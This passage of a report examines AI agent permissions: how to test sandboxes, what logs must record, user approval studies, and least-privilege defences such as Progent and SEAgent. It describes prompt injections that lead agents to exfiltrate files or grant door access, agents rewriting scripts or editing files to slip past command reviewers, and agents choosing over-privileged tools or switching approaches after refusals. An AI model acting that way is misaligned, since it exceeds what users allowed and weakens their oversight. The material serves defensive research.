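The MCP row takes some care because the calendar server may offer no tool for reading files. Asking the assistant to read the dummy file through the calendar would then fail, but the server's process could still open the file if its code included an instruction to do so. To test what the process can do, someone can write a small throwaway server that attempts all three actions and start it the same way as the calendar server.

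Other mistakes can make a test falsely reassuring. The model may refuse to try the command, which leaves the boundary untested. The tester should look for an error from the operating system or the agent program, and rephrase the request if the model declines. In Claude Code, typing the command into the agent directly doesn't test the sandbox, because commands typed by the user run outside it. A command may also fail because of a spelling mistake, which the tester can rule out by first checking that the same command works on a permitted file.

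Testing each route separately does not show what the agent can do by combining them. In the table, the file tool can read the dummy file and the browser can reach the test domain, so the agent can probably send the file's contents out. To confirm this, the owner can ask the agent to copy the random string from the dummy file into a form on the test site, then search the site's records for the string.

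A successful test proves that a path exists, but a failed one applies only to the route, version and settings that the owner tried. The tests are therefore worth repeating after an update, a new extension or a change of settings. Testing forbidden domains does not show what the agent can do on permitted ones.

### What logs must record

Logs are the main evidence of which permissions an agent has used, but an ordinary log can make a theft look like normal work. If malicious instructions in a stranger's invoice lead the agent to email a contract to an outside address, the log may contain only a permitted browser action that succeeded. Anthropic warns that disclosures caused by such instructions in tool results are recorded as successful, authorised calls, and that investigators have no later signal to find. It therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although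 this adds delay and misses some attacks.

To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would have to know where the idea for the email came from. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the agent program write a record whenever information moves, for example from a web page into the conversation, from the conversation into a stored memory, or from one agent to another. For an action, the record would contain:

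- the tool and its arguments;
- the time;
- the approval or rule that allowed the action, and how many times the agent has used that approval;
- the source of the information behind the action, and how far the program trusts that source;
- any task and permissions that the agent passed to another agent.

With these records, an investigator could trace a harmful action back through several sessions. If the assistant read a hostile invoice in March, saved part of it to memory and acted on it in April, the investigator could follow the April record back to the invoice, which would not be possible with only a list of April's tool calls.

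Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 simulated runs, half of which had a deliberately introduced fault. There were six kinds of fault, with 20 runs each, including hostile instructions from outside and the reuse of an old approval. One comparison was based on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

| Type of record | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
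|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Standard OpenTelemetry records for AI agents | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Proposed records, with simple automatic checks | 91.7% | 0% |
| Proposed records, with additional checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% |

The researchers chose faults that their own records were designed to expose, so the figures are weak evidence of detection rates in ordinary use. The 16.7% for tool calls corresponds to 20 runs, the size of a single category, and a different mix of faults would have changed it. The test does support the narrower point that a list of tool calls omits information needed to recognise several kinds of failure. Text records need little storage, about half a megabyte per thousand, but archived screenshots need far more.

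Detailed logs create a privacy risk because they can contain private messages and documents that the agent handled. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping fingerprints of the data in the main log and the full text in a separate encrypted or restricted store.

### Who can alter or read the logs

A log is weak evidence if the agent can edit it. In the example setup, the assistant's shell runs under the owner's account, so it could change or delete any log that account can write to. A local MCP server or a hook could do the same.

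Hash chaining makes some changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and each record in the chain includes the hash of the one before. If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. But a program that can rewrite the whole file can also recompute all the later hashes. Madatha acknowledges a related weakness in his own tool. Its default integrity check on the list of installed components detects accidental damage, but not forgery by a program running under the same account.

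The log needs to be somewhere the agent cannot write freely, such as a separate account or another computer that accepts new records but no changes to old ones. Shah and Kathrotia's design requires this. They also assume that the agent program is sound and that the operator does not rewrite the log, so a dispute between a user and a dishonest operator would need further evidence. An attacker might also get the agent to act in a way that the program doesn't record. For example, if the log records that a script started but not which files it opened, the log will understate the exercised permissions.

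Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Many companies use endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software could not observe activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The boundary that contains Claude also keeps the software out, so it detects only that a virtual machine is running. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

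Letting an agent read the logs can also be dangerous. After the phishing exercise in which Claude sent out cloud credentials, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt internally on Slack. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack and might follow the prompt. The team added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would reveal whether an agent had picked up the prompt. An owner who asks an assistant to search its logs for suspicious instructions takes the same risk, and should give that assistant no shell, no signed-in browser and no way to send data out.

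## Can ordinary users review and set their agent's permissions?

Testing boundaries and reading logs take technical skill, but everyone who uses an agent makes decisions about its permissions. Users answer approval prompts while the agent works, write rules in advance, such as "never delete email", and may also review the whole configuration to work out what it allows. Researchers have studied how people do the first two tasks. No study appears to have tested whether people without technical backgrounds can do the third, which is the only one that could reveal what combined permissions allow.

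Smartphones raised a similar problem. Android once listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept them all or do without the app. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied whether people noticed and understood these permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research on Android permissions as showing that users paid limited attention to them and had a limited understanding of them.

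Phones can ask for permissions when an app is installed or, as they mostly do now, when the app needs something, such as the user's location. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that neither approach suits agents well. At installation, nobody knows what data a future request will need. Asking each time interrupts the user, who wanted the agent to work alone.

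### What approval rates can show

Most of the data on approval prompts comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. The company sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

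A high approval rate does not by itself prove that a user is careless, because most requests may be harmless. If 3% of an agent's requests are harmful, a user who reads every prompt and makes no mistakes will approve 97% of all requests. A user who rejects 3% of prompts at random will also approve 97%, including nearly all the harmful ones. Telling these two users apart requires knowing which requests they should have rejected.

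Anthropic compares permission prompts with the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a larger piece of work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap doesn't show how many dangerous commands users would miss.

An experiment with a known dangerous request gives better evidence. Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

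The decline is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and testers with long sessions may have differed in other ways. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated reviewer. Even so, a rejection rate of 13.6% is so low that real users could reject several times as many dangerous commands and still miss many.

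Reducing the number of permission prompts is one remedy. Anthropic says the sandbox in Claude Code cut them by 84%. The company does not report whether users judged the remaining prompts more carefully.

Users also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Code. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of the agent's steps. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

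This approach depends on the user noticing the problem in time. A developer can stop an agent that is editing the wrong file and restore the old version. But the owner in the example setup could not recall an email by interrupting the assistant after it was sent. Anthropic also warns that users need enough technical knowledge and attention to notice when an agent goes off course.

### How software practitioners decide

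Usage data shows what people clicked but not why. Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about their reasons in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Of these 107, 47.7% reported reading permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, since people may not notice or admit that they are paying less attention. One interviewee said that reading every request would defeat the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

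About three quarters of practitioners (76.6%) check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. A person can therefore approve most requests quickly and still stop at the risky ones, which is another reason not to equate a high approval rate with carelessness. But selective checking works only if the person recognises a risky request, which most of Anthropic's testers did not.

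The survey also asked which permissions people would grant:

| Permission or condition | Response | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| A controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
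| Administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |

These are sensible rules of thumb for one permission at a time, but they can fail when permissions combine. Nearly everyone was more comfortable with read-only access, but an agent that can read a credential file can send its contents elsewhere if another permission lets it send data out. A person who refuses to share sensitive data may approve read access to a home folder without thinking of the credentials inside it.

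An approval can also cover more than the user intended. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others too. Another interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach complied with the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues conclude that users need a way to reject an entire approach as well as a single action.

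The respondents were volunteers who described their own behaviour, and all of them worked with software, so their answers provide little evidence about people who have never used a command line. Still, experience does not remove the difficulty. In the full survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

### Rules written in advance

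A rule could spare users many prompts by settling a type of decision once, but developers often write very broad rules. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule to let some shell commands run without approval. It also reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect.

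Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost anything, and if they are shares of rule-writers, about half did. Either way, many developers use rules mainly to stop permission prompts, and a rule about Python may not look as broad as it is.

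People without a software background might do better with plain-language rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software.

Each participant supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, which included sorting an inbox, getting to an airport and wrapping up travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it had been given, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested. Participants saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, under one of three designs:

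- With per-action approval, 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With model review, 44 people decided on ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach. A language model had approved the other eight before the study.
- With user-written rules, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

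The user-written rules gave the weakest protection, blocking 39.6% of overreach, compared with 59.6% for per-action approval and 53.9% for model review. After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). The difference from model review was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead under all three designs.

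The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But participants also spent time setting the rules, and with that included, the average total time was 129 seconds, compared with 142 for per-action approval. The difference in time could easily be due to chance.

### Why the rules blocked so little

The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". As a result, 199 of the 245 attempts at overreach in this group led to a prompt, and participants approved 133 of those. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved about nine out of ten of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

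The table shows the share of prompts that participants approved for each case of overreach.

| Action | Per-action approval | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
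| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because Yan counted any action the assigned tasks did not call for as overreach, even if a participant might have welcomed it. Most people in every group approved the call to the airport. When that call is excluded, participants still approved 61% of prompts under user-written rules, compared with 32% under per-action approval.

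The approval rates in the last column also exclude people who had chosen "allow" or "never" for the category, so the groups in the table are not strictly comparable. This does not affect the overall result, because the share of overreach blocked is calculated from all participants and actions.

Yan did not ask people with rules why they approved more. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything unreasonable. The choice of "ask" is easier to explain. Before the simulated day, participants judged two examples in each category. In 66 cases they judged the two differently, and in 53 of those they later chose "ask". Someone who wants the assistant to pay for a necessary ride but not for an optional extra can't express that in a single rule about spending.

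That explanation does not cover private information, where both actions were overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked both without affecting any necessary action, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and ten chose "never". They did not know what would come up that day, so keeping the decision open may have seemed reasonable. Some also changed their minds. Participants approved 24 of the 56 prompted actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

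Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least overreach. A permission screen that makes people feel in control may therefore not protect them any better.

### Limits of the simulation

The simulated day involved no real money, messages or accounts, and participants finished the study in about 11 minutes on average. People might guard their own bank records more closely, or become less careful after months of prompts. The four categories were coarse, and narrower rules might have produced fewer "ask" choices. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study does not isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

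Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone. In the original sample, the rules still blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval, so the later recruits did not create the effect. But only 16 people in that sample used the rules.

In some respects, the simulation was easier than real use. Every prompt described the action in plain words, and no attacker tried to mislead anyone. The study also treated each action separately. A participant could let the assistant read recent bank transactions and later let it post publicly about the trip. Together, these approvals could let a real agent publish details of the transactions, but the user would see no warning of this in either prompt.

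A real system would also need to identify which tools have which consequences. Yan built a program that uses a language model to categorize each tool from its description. In a simulation with 120 tools, "never" rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. The program categorizes each tool as a whole, not each use of it. A shell can both list receipts and delete them, so a rule against deletion would have to block the whole shell or allow some deletions. The experiment with people did not use this program.

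### Knowing what a task needs

A person has to know which permissions a task requires in order to grant only those. Wu and colleagues examined this with 205 people in the United States, who imagined training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data to complete a request, such as booking a trip. In five of them, the assistant also asked for data the task did not require. All 20 questions included a warning that this might happen.

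No participant made the right choice for every type of data, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the types. Almost everyone (97%) shared unnecessary data at least once, and about 91% withheld necessary data at least once. People were more careful with data they recognised as sensitive. They withheld social security numbers in about 46% of cases where the task required them, but often shared workspace names when the task did not require them.

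Participants had also indicated which data they thought each request required. They shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and refused to share it 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it was not. Better information about what a task needs might therefore prevent many excessive permissions. This comparison does not prove it, however, because people who recognised unnecessary data may also have been more cautious.

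The scenarios were imaginary, and the researchers decided what each tool needed. In real tasks, those needs can be less clear. For the expenses task, the owner would have to know whether all the receipts are in the downloads folder and the mailbox, or some are elsewhere in the home folder. An owner who isn't sure has a practical reason to grant access to everything.

### Reviewing a whole configuration

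To review the example setup as a whole, the owner would have to know that the cloud credential file exists, that the shell can read it, and that the browser can send it out.

The studies of prompts and rules give only indirect evidence about how well people would review an agent's permissions. They suggest that people often misjudge what a task needs and prefer to leave decisions open. But people who click through prompts may be more careful in a yearly review, because they can take as long as they need and ask someone else for advice, with no agent waiting for an answer.

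Researchers could answer part of this question by giving people without technical backgrounds a setup with several known problems, such as a readable credential file and a calendar server with full access to the account. They would count the problems each person found and the harmless permissions each person removed, and check whether the changes closed the dangerous paths. Comparing an ordinary settings screen with a diagram of what the agent can reach would show whether better presentation helps. Until someone runs such a test, claims that users can control an agent by reviewing its settings rest on little evidence.

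In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of practitioners wanted lasting records of what the agent had done, 56.1% wanted finer controls and 45.8% wanted to see what the agent had accessed. But 42.1% already skipped or stopped reading the agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information. More detail could make this worse unless the software picks out the important parts.

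### The case for clearer user controls

One response to these findings is to improve users' controls. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, argue that no single policy can be right for every user of a product, because people want different things. Their example is a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This would frustrate a traveller who books through a specialist agency and permit too much for someone who never wants an agent to share those details.

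In a study by Wu and colleagues, participants let the assistant always share data in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance, and choices also varied within these areas. A developer could not set one default that matched all these preferences.

Researchers have proposed many ways to let users set their own permissions. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 and identified three recurring aims:

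- Twelve try to reduce the user's effort, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting what the user wants.
- Eleven express rules in a formal language with a precise meaning, which leaves less room for misinterpretation.
- Twelve enforce rules without relying on a model's judgement, so the same action under the same rule always gets the same result.

None of the proposals fully achieves all three. Rules in ordinary language are easy to write, but something has to translate them into precise terms, and a model can make mistakes doing so. Formal rules avoid that problem, but few laptop owners could write them. Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission.

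The researchers also examined five commercial products in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. These products generally either asked the user often or left decisions to an automated reviewer that the user could barely control. ChatGPT required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and users could not approve actions in advance. The researchers found no way to set permissions for agent mode's remote browser, where the agent used Gmail without asking.

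The labels on settings could also mislead. Claude offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it once created an email draft without asking, and a technical record marked the action as not requiring approval. A cautious owner who chose this option would have had no way to make Claude ask every time. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date, but the example shows why a test of user controls should check the agent's behavior as well as the labels on its settings.

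Several improvements would address problems found in the studies. Yan suggests that a permission screen should show which kinds of action would trigger a prompt before the user chooses "ask". The software could also propose narrower rules. For example, if the user repeatedly approves messages to the accounts department, it could offer to allow that recipient and keep asking about others. Before a reversible action, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how the user can undo an action.

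However, a system that learns from users' earlier decisions can repeat their mistakes. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted participants' permission choices with 85.1% accuracy, but a model that imitates people who share too much will also share too much. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Users therefore need to consider a suggested rule deliberately, but they may approve it as quickly as any other prompt.

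### The case for fixed boundaries

The alternative is to set limits that do not depend on the user's judgement, as Anthropic did for the office workers who use Claude Cowork. Anthropic gives the example of a shell command that finds and deletes temporary files in a folder, which it says these users shouldn't have to judge. An office worker may not be able to tell this command from one that deletes everything, however carefully they read it. Reducing fatigue would therefore not solve the problem, although fatigue does make it worse.

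A fixed boundary also works as well on the hundredth request as on the first. Yan's results allow a rough estimate of its effect. Participants with user-written rules allowed 36 of 70 attempts to read private information. If the assistant had had no access to that information, and all other decisions had stayed the same, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 39.6% to 54.3%, and no necessary action would have failed.

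But this estimate relies on hindsight, because none of the tasks assigned in the experiment required private information. The expenses task does, since the receipts are in the owner's mailbox. A boundary that blocked all private data would prevent the assistant from completing it.

Fixed boundaries work poorly whenever wanted and unwanted actions need the same access. In Yan's experiment, the necessary ride and the unnecessary lounge pass both cost money, so a ban on spending would have blocked both and a $40 limit would have allowed both. Only the user could say which purchase they wanted. The isolation designs described earlier have the same weakness, because they control which files and sites an agent can reach but not whether it uses them as the user wants.

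Somebody also has to choose the boundary. In a company, an administrator can do this for employees who lack the expertise. On a personal laptop, the product's developer or the owner has to do it, and the owner still has to select the right folder and decide which extensions to install. A product can make those choices fewer and simpler, but an owner who selects the whole home folder will lose most of the protection.

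The two approaches suit different kinds of decision. The expenses task doesn't require the cloud credential file or changes to the agent's own settings, so a fixed limit could block both without asking the owner. Which receipts to claim depends on facts only the owner knows. Submitting the form also needs the owner's judgement, but not an approval prompt. The assistant, without permission to submit the form, could fill it in and leave it open for the owner to check the amounts and submit.

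## How can permissions be narrowed to the task at hand?

An assistant asked to fill in an expenses form doesn't need permission to submit it, but will need that permission if the owner next asks it to submit the form. Permissions may even have to change during a task, as the agent learns what the work involves.

A general permission can far exceed what one request needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through a common type of access token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access, but the assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

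### Five levels of narrowing

A developer can apply least privilege at five levels: the tools a model is shown, the steps at which it may call them, the arguments it may supply, the data the tools return, and the permissions it passes to a sub-agent (another agent it starts for part of the work). The table shows how each level applies to the expenses task, assuming the developer has built narrow tools to replace the general ones.

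| Level | Before narrowing | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Shell, file tool, browser and calendar | Receipt search, PDF reader, file mover, form filler and calendar reader |
| Use at each step | Any tool at any time | The form filler only after the search for receipts has ended |
| Arguments | Any command, path or web address | Reads from the downloads folder, writes to the receipts folder, and one form on the expenses site |
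| Data returned | Whole messages and files | Sender, date and attachment of messages with receipts, and the dates of trips |
| Sub-agents | All the assistant's permissions | One PDF to read, and no tools |

Hiding tools from an agent is simple but coarse. If a task requires emailing one colleague, hiding the email tool prevents the task, while showing it lets the agent email anyone. Limiting the recipient to that colleague solves this.

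Limits on arguments work best when the permitted value comes from the user. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on CaMeL, a defence that plans the order of tool calls from the user's request alone. In the test, a homeowner asked an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added another ID to that message. The agent made the calls it had planned, but gave the attacker access. In the expenses task, a rule can fix the website and the form, but the amounts have to come from receipts that strangers wrote.

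Shah and Kathrotia propose checking that a sub-agent's permissions are a subset of those of the agent that started it. Ordinary code can make this comparison without a model. Some systems surveyed in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) build the limit into a signed token, so that an agent can add restrictions before passing the token on but can't remove any.

A subset check doesn't stop one agent from using another's permissions. Ji and colleagues installed a malicious search agent that had no access to a smart lock. It sent a message asking the lock's agent to open the front door, and that agent complied. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should check each tool call against what the original user delegated, not just whether the agent making the call holds a valid credential.

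### Rules written for each request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. One rule might let the file tool write only to the receipts folder. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent then receives an error message with the reason and can try something else.

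A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside material. These rules may turn out to be too narrow. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. Only after opening the email does the agent learn that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack. Progent can therefore change the rules after each tool call:

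1. A model considers the request and the call, but not the result, and decides whether the rules might need an update.
2. If they might, a model reads the result and proposes new rules.
3. A solver, a program that answers logical questions by proof, compares the new rules with the old ones.

Progent applies a rule update automatically if the new rules allow no tool calls that the old ones blocked. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. In the example, adding the Slack tool is an expansion, but limiting it to messages to the user is not. One of the recent messages contains a prompt injection that asks the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the injection deceives the model that proposes rules, the model may try to add the email tool, but the solver will classify that change as an expansion.

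Shi and colleagues tested several ways of handling expansions on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections.

| Setting | Successful attacks | Decisions left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% | None |
| First rules stay in force throughout | 2.5% | None |
| Progent accepts every expansion | 1.0% | None |
| A careful person reviews expansions | 0% | The first rules, and about 6% of updates |

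Most of Progent's protection came from its initial rules. Accepting every expansion of permissions did slightly better than keeping the rules fixed, because updates also removed permissions. On a second benchmark, with every expansion accepted, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. On both benchmarks, agents using Progent largely kept their ability to complete ordinary tasks.

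The 0% result depends on the reviewer recognising a malicious recipient and refusing it. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, only 13.6% of testers recognised and refused the command. Shi and colleagues also excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade an agent to book a different hotel, because these need no permission beyond what the task requires.

The solver proves only whether the rules have become broader. If the initial rules are already too broad, Progent enforces them as written, and if they are too narrow, the agent fails or requests an expansion. Leading models made both mistakes on AuthBench, a benchmark cited in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026), withholding access that a task required and granting access that it did not.

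### Labels and information paths

Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, uses fixed labels instead of new rules for each request. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which programs cannot change the central policy that governs all their access. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its effects are, and whether its results are private or trustworthy.

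While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of how information moves between the user, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, it searches the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks a write of moderate or high sensitivity if unverified outside information came earlier on the path. Another blocks email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. Unlike a list of allowed tools, these rules directly address combinations of permissions.

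Ji and colleagues recommend that developers or service providers assign the labels, since they know how the tools work. In the tests, a model assigned them and people corrected its mistakes. When a call matches no rule, SEAgent allows it and may let an attack through, whereas Progent blocks it and may stop useful work.

With these labels, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo or on a second prompt-injection benchmark. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly stopped two, or 5.13% of the tasks that required three or more tools. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or registering an appointment. Ji and colleagues note that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these errors. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the new label would also let a stranger's text influence a health record.

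The same rule could block the expenses task. Webmail contains unverified text from outside, and filling in the form is a write, which SEAgent would block if the form counts as moderately sensitive. The owner could add an exception for this path, but a fake invoice would follow the same path. The attack results and the false alarms also come from different benchmarks, so they do not show that one set of rules can stop every attack and still permit ordinary tasks in the same setting.

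### Why a shell defeats rules about commands

Suppose the owner keeps the shell and uses Progent to allow two actions: writing files in the receipts folder and running convert.py, a script in that folder. The assistant could replace the contents of the script and then run it, and both calls would match the rules. The new script could open the cloud credential file because its process runs under the owner's account.

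The solver would report nothing, because the set of permitted calls, A(P), did not grow. But the effect of this call depends on a file that the assistant can edit, so even a change that the solver correctly classifies as narrower, such as removing every command except this one, might hardly reduce what the agent can do.

A rule that allows any Python program is even broader, because such a program can do whatever its process may do, including deleting files and contacting other computers. Forbidding the usual delete command doesn't help if a line of Python can delete the same file. SEAgent's labels don't suit a shell any better, because each label covers a whole tool. If the shell were labelled as highly sensitive, the assistant couldn't use it after reading one web page, and if it were given a low sensitivity label, the rule would never apply to it.

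The limit therefore has to apply to the process as well as the command. If the altered script ran in a sandbox where it could only read the downloads folder and write to the receipts folder, and couldn't connect to anything, it could still ruin the receipts but couldn't open the credential file. A list of permitted commands is still useful on top of the sandbox, to catch mistakes and reduce prompts. The calendar server needs to be confined in a similar way. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes AgentBound, a system that confines the processes of MCP servers.

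For the expenses task, the owner could also replace the shell with three narrow tools for moving, renaming and converting PDF files. Rules about arguments work much better for a tool that only moves files than for a shell. A coding agent still needs a shell, because running new programs is a large part of its job.

### Approval by another model

A model can judge whether an action makes sense in context, which a pattern of permitted commands can't. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode makes this kind of judgment.

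Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, but Tu and Tu point out that this figure comes from a curated set of 52 cases. That is about nine misses, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. If misses were independent, an agent that attempted five overeager actions would get at least one past the classifier about 61% of the time (1 − 0.83^5).

Members of the SEAgent team later ran a stress test of auto mode, *Measuring the permission gate* (2026). Tu and Tu report that it found miss rates as high as 81%, and that 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. Neither test's miss rate describes ordinary use, since both tests relied on selected cases. But a better classifier would not fix the scope problem, because the classifier never judges those actions. Tu and Tu explain that an agent can sometimes get the same effect as a reviewed command by editing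 a file, which may not get the same review.

This is a version of the shell problem, because a command reviewer has to cover every way of producing an effect. Anthropic relies on auto mode mainly where limits on the environment are unavailable.

### Do agents choose lesser permissions unprompted?

Narrow permissions matter more because many agents do not prefer the least powerful tool that would do the job. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. The study appears to be the one behind ToolPrivBench, a benchmark with the same number of scenarios. According to Tu and Tu, each scenario offers a weaker and a stronger tool, either of which can complete the task. The benchmark records whether the agent picks the stronger one at the start or switches to it after the weaker one fails temporarily.

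In the expenses task, the PDF reader might briefly be unable to access the downloads folder. A restrained assistant would try again, while another might use the shell to search the whole home folder. The owner would see the same completed form in both cases, and neither involves an attacker.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest that agents overreach partly because the part of the agent that plans its actions can't see what a permission costs. They propose giving each agent a budget and a price for every permission beyond a small basic set. The price would rise as the agent approached a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of that combination already present, the multiplier is

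1 / (1 − φ).

Meta's Rule of Two forbids an agent from combining three properties. In a pricing scheme based on this rule, one property multiplies the price by 1.5, two multiply it by 3, and the system refuses the third. The agent could compare prices before choosing a tool and give up permissions it no longer needed. Nobody has yet shown that models would use such prices sensibly, and Parkinson and colleagues present this as an open question.

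Tu and Tu instead tried to train restraint into a model. They took Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and gave it 1,500 tasks in a controlled environment with a terminal and MCP tools. A program scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority:

- changing data
- running code
- reaching outside the environment
- reading secrets
- affecting a broad range of things
- leaving lasting changes

Each task had a sufficient level for every score, and the training penalised only the amount above that level. For example, a model that had to read a bug report and suggest a repair lost points for trying to edit the code, even if the environment blocked the attempt.

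On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and the share with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Task success also rose, so the model did not become safer merely by doing less. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that run scored 97.63% and the other two about 86%.

The restraint did not transfer well to unfamiliar settings. On ToolPrivBench, the original model chose excessive privileges in 45.2% of scenarios and the trained one in 45.0%. Further training on 400 tasks, half of them in the style of that benchmark, lowered the rate to 38.05%, and an explicit instruction to use minimal privileges lowered it to 26.65%. Tu and Tu conclude that such training complements permission checks and sandboxes but can't replace them.

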